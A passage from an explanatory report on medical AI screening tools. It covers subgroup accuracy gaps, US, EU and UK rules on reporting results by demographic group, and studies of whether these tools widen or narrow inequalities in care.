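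They proposed choosing models that contain little demographic information, but later evidence for this approach is mixed. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained chest X-ray models in Boston and tested them at Stanford after altering the images in three ways. Cropping cut each image to a box around the lungs, masking blanked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, and a third method sharpened local contrast. They measured how well a new last layer could identify race from each model's features.

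| Results at Stanford | AUC for identifying race | AUC for disease | Average racial difference in AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced the information about race with almost no loss of accuracy. But removing this information did not always make performance more equal across racial groups. Masking removed the most information and left the racial difference in performance as large as before, while the contrast method removed none and still reduced the difference a little. In Boston, where the original difference was only 0.033, cropping increased it slightly. The study gives no margins of error for these differences, and some of the changes could easily be chance.

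This later work does not overturn the finding that a correction made at one hospital may fail at another. Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the 2024 study, told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. This avoids moving a model between hospitals, but few hospitals have enough cases in every group, and in the intensive-care experiment, adding data from the same hospital sometimes reduced accuracy for minority patients. A hospital that buys a corrected model instead will need to measure each group's error rates on its own patients and repeat the check when its equipment changes. A threshold can become unsuitable within a few years, as Google's did in London breast screening.

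## What must developers report about subgroups, and what do they report?

As of December 2026, none of the main device rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires developers of screening classifiers to publish accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier works for its older or minority patients often can't find any results from the developer for those groups.

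### The United States

Most screening classifiers need FDA clearance before companies can sell them. Nearly all go through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route doesn't require clinical testing (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

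FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that companies collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, and it names race, ethnicity, sex and age. It also includes an example of a "model card", a short description of a model for the public summary that accompanies a clearance. Guidance isn't law, and FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required.

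FDA still marked the document as a draft in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* had put the final version on FDA's lower-priority list, which covers documents the agency would publish "as resources permit" in the year to September 2026. FDA's reviewers can ask for group results when they assess a particular device, but the public may never see them.

A separate rule applies to the hospitals, clinics and insurers that use the tools. The federal health department published it in the Federal Register (2024) under section 1557, the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. One provision covers "patient care decision support tools", including screening tools, as Fierce Healthcare reported. Health providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input,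 and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The duty to identify tools may not cover a chest X-ray model that receives only the image, even though neural networks can recognise race in images. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the model's use.

A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. In June 2026 HHS, the health department, announced that it would keep enforcing the protections covering race, age and other aspects of sex discrimination. It didn't mention the provision on decision tools, so that provision seems to remain in force. It is less clear how actively HHS will enforce it. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology called the department's intentions unclear because the department had removed several online compliance resources and gone through a large reorganisation.

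The rule requires a hospital to try to reduce the risk of discrimination. The developer holds most of the information, but the rule gives the hospital no right to see the developer's results by group.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more, at least on paper. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need assessment by an outside body. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will serve. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

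The Act also requires the instructions for use, which hospitals receive, to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", according to Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which regulators and assessment bodies can read, to include accuracy for the groups the system is meant for. Neither provision obliges the developer to publish the figures.

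None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, moved the start date for them to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Tools already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

Developers planning studies today may never have to produce group results under the AI Act, because its requirements could be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the Act. A separate proposal to revise medical device law would go much further by taking devices out of the high-risk requirements by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in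 vitro medical device regulation*, although the Commission could bring individual requirements back. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, the Council of the EU (2026) reports.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but they don't specifically require developers to break accuracy down by group. In 2021 the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, issued principles of good machine learning practice jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles call for data that represent the intended patients, but they aren't binding.

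NHS buyers add their own checks. Their standard checklist for digital products, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, covers clinical safety, data protection, security and ease of use, but not accuracy by ethnicity. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, in its evidence standards, asks companies how they have dealt with health inequalities and bias. Under the Equality Act, NHS bodies must also consider equality when making decisions, and could ask for results by group on that basis.

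BS 30440 (2023) is a British standard for healthcare AI that outside auditors can check a product against. To meet it, a company must provide evidence of clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work and socially equitable outcomes. The standard is voluntary, and a company can show its evidence to the auditor without publishing it.

| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 | Must developers produce group results? | Must they publish them? |
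|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft at last check, in July | No, only recommended | No |
| Section 1557 rule | In force, apart from gender identity | No, the duties fall on care providers and insurers | No |
| EU AI Act | Applies to devices from August 2028 | Yes, for the groups a tool is meant for | No, but hospitals get them "when appropriate" |
| British device regulations | In force | No specific duty | No |
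| BS 30440 | Voluntary | Only as evidence for an audit | No |

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Researchers who publish a study face more detailed expectations, mainly because many journals ask them to complete a reporting checklist.

Under TRIPOD+AI, published by Collins, Moons and colleagues in 2024, researchers who study prediction models should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. They should also report how many participants there were and how many had the outcome, differences between demographic groups, and any steps they took to make the model fair.

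STARD-AI, from Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers should include a table of counts comparing the tool's results with the reference standard, give the precision of their accuracy estimates, and describe how they assessed bias and fairness. The STANDING Together recommendations deal mainly with data. Dataset owners should document who is in the data and who is missing. Developers should choose in advance the groups that matter for their tool and test its performance in each.

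These guidelines leave researchers free to choose the measure. A study could follow TRIPOD+AI and report only an AUC with a confidence interval for each group, which would hide a shift in one group's scores. A more useful minimum would be the AUC, the threshold, and the numbers of flagged and unflagged people with and without the disease in each group. Readers could then calculate sensitivity, the false positive rate and their confidence intervals.

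### What companies disclose

FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it clears, and some teams have counted how many of these summaries describe the patients tested. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that, of the 168 machine-learning devices FDA authorised in 2024, 73 had summaries with data on patients' sex and 26 on race or ethnicity. A hospital can learn from such data whom the company tested, but not how well the tool worked for them.

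Results by group are rarer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in the summaries of 691 devices. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent count. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined published studies of commercial radiology products instead.

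| Count | Material | With results or other evidence by group |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices cleared by July 2023 | 60 (9%): sex 49, age 37, race or ethnicity 17 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 devices listed by August 2024 | Sex 145 (16%), age 117 (13%) |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 | 130 (12%) |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies of 252 products | 83 (15%): sex 62, age 67, race or ethnicity 9 |

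The criteria differ slightly between rows. Windecker and colleagues recorded whether a summary gave information on sex or age groups, which may sometimes have been only the patients' characteristics. Salih and colleagues also counted descriptions of steps to reduce bias.

Reporting has probably improved. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19% of those cleared later. Salih and colleagues report a rise from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but these percentages make companies' reporting look better than it is, because they leave out 586 of the 1,105 summaries screened, which the researchers excluded for containing no relevant evidence. Over the whole period, the share is 25% of the summaries kept and 12% of all those screened. The search terms Salih and colleagues list include "bias" and "fairness" but not "subgroup" or "sex", so they relied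 on a manual check to find a plain table of results for women and men.

Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time in how often published studies reported results by group, and no sign that company sponsorship made researchers more or less likely to do so. Ten of the 62 studies of mammography products reported results by group. Of the 252 products, 52 had at least one study that gave both the number of patients and the results for each group, and 135 had only one validation study of any kind.

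Prospective trials add little information about subgroups. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. Of those trials, 27% reported any subgroup analysis and three reported race or ethnicity, according to epocrates.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan had a package insert reporting performance by age, sex or ethnicity. The EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices, so researchers can't make the same count there.

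These figures measure what companies have made public. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company tested its tool in every group and showed the FDA the results, or never checked.

### The dispute over mandatory publication

Supporters of a duty to publish can point out how little an overall figure reveals about one group. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, in which every missed case belongs to the same group:

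lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (the group's share of the cases)

A tool with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% in women if women make up 47% of the cases. It could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of the cases, because it misses 16% of all cases. A real tool is unlikely to fail so completely in one group, but such a failure would be consistent with the overall figure.

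The main objection to reporting subgroup results is that the samples are too small. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 participants among the devices whose summaries gave a number. If half of them had the disease and a tenth of those were Black, the sensitivity for Black patients would rest on 15 people, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Publishing that figure could make a tool look more or less biased than it is. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis products may be too small to analyse women and men separately, even though both groups are usually large.

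Results from small subgroups are imprecise, which is a reason to publish them with counts and confidence intervals rather than withhold them. Pooling ten studies that each had 40 cancers in the same group would cut the margin of error from about 12 percentage points to 4. Researchers can do this only if each study reports its subgroup results and all the studies used the same version of the tool and the same threshold. Voluntary reporting would distort the pooled figure if companies published mainly their good results. A company that discloses a gap may also look worse than a competitor that never checked, and requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage.

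Privacy is a more serious problem for ethnicity than for age or sex. European data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, so developers need a legal basis to use them. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow developers and hospitals to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. They can't pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

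Published totals carry much less privacy risk than patients' records, but totals for very small groups can still identify people. If a report showed that a named hospital had two Black women over 80 with cancer and that the tool missed one of them, somebody might recognise her. Merging small groups or leaving out the hospital's name would usually prevent this, though merging hides the results for each group.

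Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because their training data, model design and choice of threshold can be valuable to competitors. Sensitivity and false positive rates by group reveal little about these, so the need for confidentiality is a better reason to withhold the design than the results. Companies probably worry more about losing sales to a rival whose figures look better because it tested on patients who were easier to classify.

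An independent test platform addresses that fear by running every product on the same patients' data, as the London eye-screening evaluation did. The software runs where the data is held, so a health service needn't send patients' ethnicity to each developer. The published London results also name each product, so buyers can compare products directly.

But only 8 of the 25 invited companies took part, and a voluntary platform can't test products whose makers decline. A health service could fix this by buying only from companies whose products have been tested. It would still need stored images with reliable diagnoses for each disease, and results from one city might not hold elsewhere.

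After a software update, published group results, including those from the original clearance, may no longer describe the version a hospital is using. FDA lets companies get specified changes approved in advance, and Almarie and colleagues found plans for such changes in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024. A platform that keeps its test images can run the new version on them if the company agrees or the purchase contract requires it.

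## Do the gaps make care less equal in clinical use?

A gap in sensitivity affects only one of the steps between illness and treatment. The service must invite people, and they must attend. Then the tool must flag those who are ill, a clinician must act on the flag, the patient must get to a follow-up appointment, and the treatment must help. Groups can differ at every step, and a new tool can change several steps at once. Even a complete table of error rates by group, which developers seldom publish, isn't enough for a hospital to predict whether its care will become more or less equal.

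### From a flag to treatment

The share of sick people who end up with treatment is a product:

share treated = attendance × sensitivity × share of flags that clinicians act on × share of patients who complete follow-up

Each share is out of the sick people who got through the previous step. The table applies the formula to an invented disease in a majority and a minority group, assuming that clinicians act on every flag. At present, patients have to travel to a specialist for the examination, and fewer minority patients do.

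| Each pair: majority, minority | Attend | Sensitivity | Complete follow-up | Treated per 1,000 sick people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist examination, as now | 60%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 80% | 432, 216 |
| Less accurate tool in every local clinic | 65%, 60% | 85%, 75% | 80%, 80% | 442, 360 |
| Equally accurate tool, mostly in well-funded clinics | 80%, 32% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 80% | 576, 230 |
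| Equally accurate tool everywhere, overloaded hospitals in minority areas | 65%, 60% | 90%, 90% | 85%, 45% | 497, 243 |

The less accurate tool has a 10-point sensitivity gap, but it reduces the difference in treatment from 216 to 82 per 1,000 because twice as many minority patients attend. The two equally accurate tools widen the difference, one through attendance and the other through follow-up, although both groups get more treatment than before.

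A tool can narrow the gap and still leave some people worse off. Of every 1,000 sick people in the minority group, 300 already saw a specialist, and 216 of them got treatment. If the less accurate tool replaced the specialist, only 180 of those 300 would get treatment. A service could avoid this by offering the tool to people who don't see a specialist now and keeping the specialist examination for those who do.

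### Net benefit in each group

The table leaves out false alarms. Net benefit includes them by subtracting a fraction of the false positives from the true positives:

net benefit = (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP) / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people screened, and t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act. The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the choice of t. Let a, b, c and d be the values of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative. At a risk of exactly t, acting and not acting are equally good, so a × t + b × (1 − t) = c × t + d × (1 − t). This rearranges to t/(1 − t) = (d − b)/(a − c), which is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a case. A doctor who sets t at 2% therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as 49 false alarms.

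In the earlier example of groups A and B, with 10,000 people screened in each and a shared threshold, the tool found 59 cases in A with 990 false alarms, and 43 cases in B with 459. If t is 2%, the net benefit is 39 per 10,000 in A and 34 in B. If t is 5%, it is 7 in A and 19 in B, so the group with more missed cases has the higher net benefit. Lowering B's threshold adds about 33 false alarms for each additional case found, so it is worthwhile only if missing one case is at least as bad as 33 false alarms.

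Ordinary net benefit has a flaw when the aim is to compare groups. If nobody gets any treatment, it is zero in every group, although the group with more disease suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the disease burden back in:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP) / N

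Here π is the share of the group who have the disease or will develop it, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a true positive. A value of 1 means that the disease burdens nobody in the group, and 0 means that everyone is ill and untreated. Unlike the AUC, the measure is collapsible, because its value for a whole population is the average of the subgroup values, weighted by group size.

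They tried the measure on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, using participants aged 40 to 70. In the first example, a model predicts each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, and anyone with a risk of at least 15% is referred to a diet and exercise programme. In a trial, one such programme reduced new cases by 58%, so λ is 0.58. The table gives the results per 10,000 people for a model that uses ethnicity as an input.

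| Ethnic group | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The Asian group gained the most because it had the most diabetes to prevent. The gap between White and Asian participants narrowed by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66), but 373 of the original 421 remained. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and gave it 32 fewer units of benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also simulated referring a random 5% of people, which narrowed the gap only by leaving both groups worse off ("levelling down").

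In the second example, a model selects people for lung scans if their six-year risk of lung cancer is at least 1.5%, with λ set at 0.20. The model adds 5.0 units per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth of the population and about 1 in the least deprived fifth, which narrows the gap between them from 42 to 38.

The researchers then limited scans to 3% of the population, which forces a choice between groups. They compared sensible ways of setting the thresholds. The one that most favoured the most deprived fifth gave that group 4.2 units per 10,000 more than the one that least favoured it, but the population average was 0.8 lower. If the fifths are equal in size, the other four lost about 2 units per 10,000 on average. People would disagree about whether this trade-off is fair, but the calculation makes its size clear.

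Both examples compare using the model with doing nothing, and λ represents everything that happens after the model flags someone. If only half of the Asian participants the model flagged joined the diabetes programme, their gain would drop to about 28, still four times the gain in White participants. The formula allows a different λ for each group, but someone has to measure each value in a working service.

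### A programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case of harm comes from a tool that American health systems were already using. It was used to identify patients for high-risk care management, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

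At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The tool did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An audit comparing the scores with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

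To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better tool would raise the share by less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a tool has to predict. The researchers also trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the model that predicted total cost, and almost twice that share, 26.7%, with the one that predicted chronic illnesses.

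Doctors' choices made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

This study compared the tool with other ways of choosing patients and measured who got a place on the programme. It included more than 6,000 Black patients, enough to detect harm to them as a group. It did not follow patients to measure how much sicker they became without the programme, so we don't know how much their health suffered. The tool also predicted the wrong target, and a smaller sensitivity gap in an imaging tool may not have effects of the same size.

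### Eye examinations in ordinary clinics

Diabetic eye screening provides the clearest evidence that a classifier can make access more equal. In the United States, clinics usually refer patients with diabetes to an eye doctor for their yearly exam, but many never go. LumineticsCore reads photographs of the retina in the clinic and gives a result without a doctor.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared Johns Hopkins clinics that introduced the AI system between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that kept referring patients elsewhere. The study included more than 17,000 patients each year.

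| Patients examined within the year | Clinics with AI: 2019, 2021 | Other clinics: 2019, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1%, 54.5% | 40.4%, 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5%, 57.4% | 40.9%, 39.7% |
| White | 45.7%, 51.0% | 40.5%, 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1%, 60.9% | 43.4%, 41.3% |
| Under 65 | 40.9%, 50.5% | 35.1%, 36.4% |
| 65 and over | 57.1%, 64.6% | 52.6%, 49.9% |
| Medicaid | 30.2%, 43.8% | 36.2%, 31.6% |

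After adjustment for differences between patients, attendance rose by 7.6 percentage points more in the clinics with AI (95% interval 5.2 to 10.1). Black patients gained about twice as much as White patients. Women gained 7 points and men gained 10.

The extra examinations probably also matter more for Black patients' sight. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, 8.7% of Black Americans with diabetes have eye disease that threatens their vision, compared with 3.6% of White Americans with diabetes. If the newly examined patients were typical of their groups, the Johns Hopkins clinics examined about 11 more Black patients and 2 more White patients with vision-threatening disease for every 1,000 patients in each group.

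A moderate accuracy gap would not cancel this gain. Attendance among Black patients rose from 45.5% to 57.4%, so even if the tool detected a fifth less disease per examination than an eye doctor, the clinics would still find as many cases as before. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure accuracy by race, and they counted examinations rather than cases found or sight saved.

Some groups gained little or nothing. Attendance rose by 2.8 points among patients who didn't speak English, but the clinics with AI had only 112 such patients in 2019. The interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 15, so the study could not have detected moderate harm to them. Johns Hopkins did not randomly choose which clinics got the system, and the comparison spans the pandemic, so something else about those clinics may explain part of the rise.

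Where a health system puts the tool may matter as much as how the tool works. The Johns Hopkins clinics that received it served poorer patients, with a mean income of about $63,000 in 2019, compared with $90,000 at the other clinics. The national pattern seems to be the reverse. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes slower uptake in under-resourced clinics that serve minority, rural and low-income communities. This slower uptake matches the third row of the invented example, in which an equally accurate tool widens the difference in treatment.

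A randomised trial avoids the problem that clinics may have differed to begin with. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral with education about why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. The authors' affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the system.

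Before the trial, 22 of the 58 Black participants had never had an eye examination, compared with 6 of the 86 White participants. Offering the examination on the spot removed that difference in the AI group. But the subgroups were far too small to show whether the tool was less accurate in any of them.

### After a positive result

An examination helps only if people with a positive result get care. In the trial, 16 of the 25 participants with a positive result (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but everyone in that group had been told to see an eye doctor, whatever the state of their eyes. About the same number of people saw one in each group, 16 and 18. The tool's advantage was in sending people who were more likely to have eye disease. A specialist's review of the images implies that about 10 of the 25 with a positive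 result had it, while none of the 18 people in the control group who saw an eye doctor did.

The nine people who didn't go for follow-up were more often Black and on Medicaid. With so few people this may be chance, but follow-up is where one would expect an inequality to reappear.

Faster results seem to make patients more likely to go for referral care. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomly assigned 275 patients who screened positive to receive either an immediate AI result or a later one from human graders. Of those given the immediate result, 51.5% went for referral care, compared with 39.6% of the others. Women and younger people were less likely to go. The overall effect on attendance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the trial had little chance of detecting a different effect in women.

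Follow-up varies between programmes. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* gives a range of 30% to 75% and describes the evidence on ethnicity as inconsistent. In *Outcomes of Glaucoma Referrals in Adults Aged 18 to 40 Years*, a study of ordinary referrals without AI, 43% of 12,050 patients never returned for the evaluation. Black patients were more likely not to return, even though their odds of having glaucoma were 1.9 times those of White patients.

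The pattern was different in London. *Effect of ethnicity and other sociodemographic factors on attendance at ophthalmology appointments* (Banks, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,793 people referred to Moorfields Eye Hospital from diabetic eye screening. Attendance was 71% in both White and Black patients and 79% in South Asian patients. It was 52% among people with no recorded ethnicity, who made up a fifth of the total, so the comparison between ethnic groups is less reliable. Age and deprivation mattered more. Attendance was 52% at ages 18 to 30, 74% at 61 to 75 and 68% at 76 to 90. It was 68% in the most deprived areas and 74% in the least deprived.

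These figures can be used to estimate how two of the accuracy gaps in the London evaluation of eight eye-screening systems would affect who reaches a specialist. With DRISTi's sensitivities and equal hospital attendance, about 64 of every 100 White patients with referable disease would reach a specialist, compared with 59 of every 100 Black patients, so most of the 7-point gap in sensitivity would remain.

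The age gap disappears when hospital attendance is taken into account. MONA's sensitivity was 14 points lower in patients aged 75 and over than in those under 30, but the youngest patients are the least likely to go to the hospital. About 47 of every 100 patients in the youngest group would reach a specialist, compared with 51 in the oldest. These estimates combine two studies of different patients, and only 102 people in Banks and colleagues' study were aged 18 to 30, so the order of the two numbers could easily be wrong. Still, improving only MONA's sensitivity in older people would not address low attendance among the young, which is just as large a problem.

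### A chatbot for talking-therapy referrals

In England, people with depression or anxiety can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, usually through an online form. Some services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot collects the same details as the form and also asks the questions from the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire. Some of the study's authors developed and sell the product.

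Habicht and colleagues studied nearly 130,000 patients, comparing services that used the chatbot with services that kept the ordinary form. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), an independent commentary, reports that self-referrals rose by 15% in services with the chatbot and 6% in those without. Among people from ethnic minorities, they rose by 29% in services with the chatbot.

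The outcome measured was the number of referrals, and Sin asks what happened to the referred patients afterwards. There is reason to worry, because *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that most minority groups were less likely than White British people to be assessed after referral, and those who were assessed were less likely to start treatment. That study covered the same national programme, under its older name, in four South London boroughs.

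If referrals rise by 29% but the share of referred patients who start treatment falls by 22%, for example from 50% to 39%, about the same number of people start treatment as before. That could happen if the number of therapists stays the same and waiting lists grow. Referral counts can't show whether this has happened, or whether the questionnaires understate depression in some groups, since the chatbot relies on people's answers.

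### Warnings on hospital wards

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system rather than a screening test, but researchers have examined its effects by group at more steps than for most tools. It predicts which patients on a Canadian hospital's general medical wards will die or need intensive care, and staff begin a standard response when it issues a high-risk alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises the main evaluation, by Verma and colleagues, which covered 13,649 admissions to those wards and 8,470 to wards without alerts.

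Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) then looked for inequalities in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*. They compared a period before the system was introduced with late 2020 to mid-2022, when it was in use. Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients, so the system raised more false alarms for them.

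Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No subgroup had a statistically significant change after correction for multiple comparisons, but this is weak reassurance because deaths were rare. In a subgroup with 1,000 admissions in each period, the comparison would have had a good chance of detecting an increase only if the death rate had at least doubled.

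The actions staff took after the alerts are more informative. They recorded vital signs more often in every group. The share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. This may mean that doctors began to have conversations they had previously neglected to have with homeless patients. But an order can also limit treatment, so whether the change was good for these patients depends on what the orders said and whether the patients agreed.

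The hospital had no reliable data on race, so the researchers used the racial make-up of patients' neighbourhoods instead. Patients can differ in race from their neighbours, which tends to obscure any racial difference in care. The researchers also had no information on how clinicians responded to individual alerts.

### Randomised breast screening trials

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence so far on how AI in breast screening affects women, because it counted interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) as well as those that screening found. But there were only 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with ordinary reading.

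Those numbers are too small to detect harm to a minority. A group that makes up a tenth of the women would have about 9 interval cancers under ordinary reading. If that number doubled to 18 with the classifier, the difference would still not be statistically significant. The increase would hardly show in the overall figures either, because better results in the other 90% of women could offset it.

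Comparisons by age are easier because every woman's age is known and the age bands can be large. But splitting the trial into two equal age groups leaves only about 45 interval cancers per group in each arm. Interval cancers would have to increase by roughly 60% in one group for the trial to have a good chance of a significant result. Pooling several trials would help if they used similar classifiers and reported the same groups.

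### Doctors with an equally accurate classifier

Experiments can test clinicians' responses to a tool more precisely than a working hospital allows. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to participants from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors first named up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a classifier's suggestion and decided whether to add it.

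Without help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who said all or most of their patients were white.

The researchers made sure that the classifier was almost equally accurate across skin tones. They used two versions, the real classifier, which was right 47% of the time, and one whose errors they had partly corrected by hand, which was right 84% of the time. The advice improved the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third. But among primary-care doctors it also widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin, because of how those doctors used the advice.

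The experiment compared doctors with advice to the same doctors without it, and it was large enough to detect the wider gap. Overall accuracy rose so much that patients with dark skin probably benefited too, though less than others, so the wider gap doesn't show that the advice harmed them. Part of the gain is built into one of the measures, because it counts the suggestion as a fourth guess, which can raise accuracy but not lower it.

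An experiment that uses a photograph and a few buttons leaves out much of what a doctor does. Primary-care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to ask for a dermatologist's opinion when the skin was dark, which might make up for some of their mistakes in a real clinic. But dermatologists were less likely to order a biopsy on dark skin for a type of lymphoma that can be fatal. A test of the classifier alone would not show either difference.

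### What stored records can add

Most studies of accuracy gaps analyse stored records and don't change anyone's care. In a typical example, Byrd (2023), *validation of a proprietary deterioration index model*, measures of bias for a commercial hospital warning score were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for people who chose not to give their ethnicity. These gaps are a good reason to check the score locally, but the study doesn't show whether nurses relied on the score or whether any patient deteriorated unnoticed.

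The British breast screening evaluations compared the tools with human readers, so they are more useful for deciding whether to replace a reader. The UK Biobank examples are further from clinical practice because their estimated benefits depend on assumed treatment effects.

Stored records let researchers collect enough cases from a small group to measure sensitivity well, which was not possible even in a trial of 106,000 women. Studies of deployed tools provide better evidence about attendance and follow-up, where the numbers are large, but much poorer evidence about missed disease.

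### Restrict the tools, or use them sooner?

One view is that a clear accuracy gap should be enough to restrict a tool, because proof of worse outcomes may never come. The groups most at risk are usually too small for a trial to detect extra deaths or missed cancers. Patients don't know when a tool has missed them, so they can't complain. The cost-based algorithm belonged to a class of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems applied to about 200 million Americans a year, so a faulty tool can do a great deal of damage while the public waits for evidence of harm.

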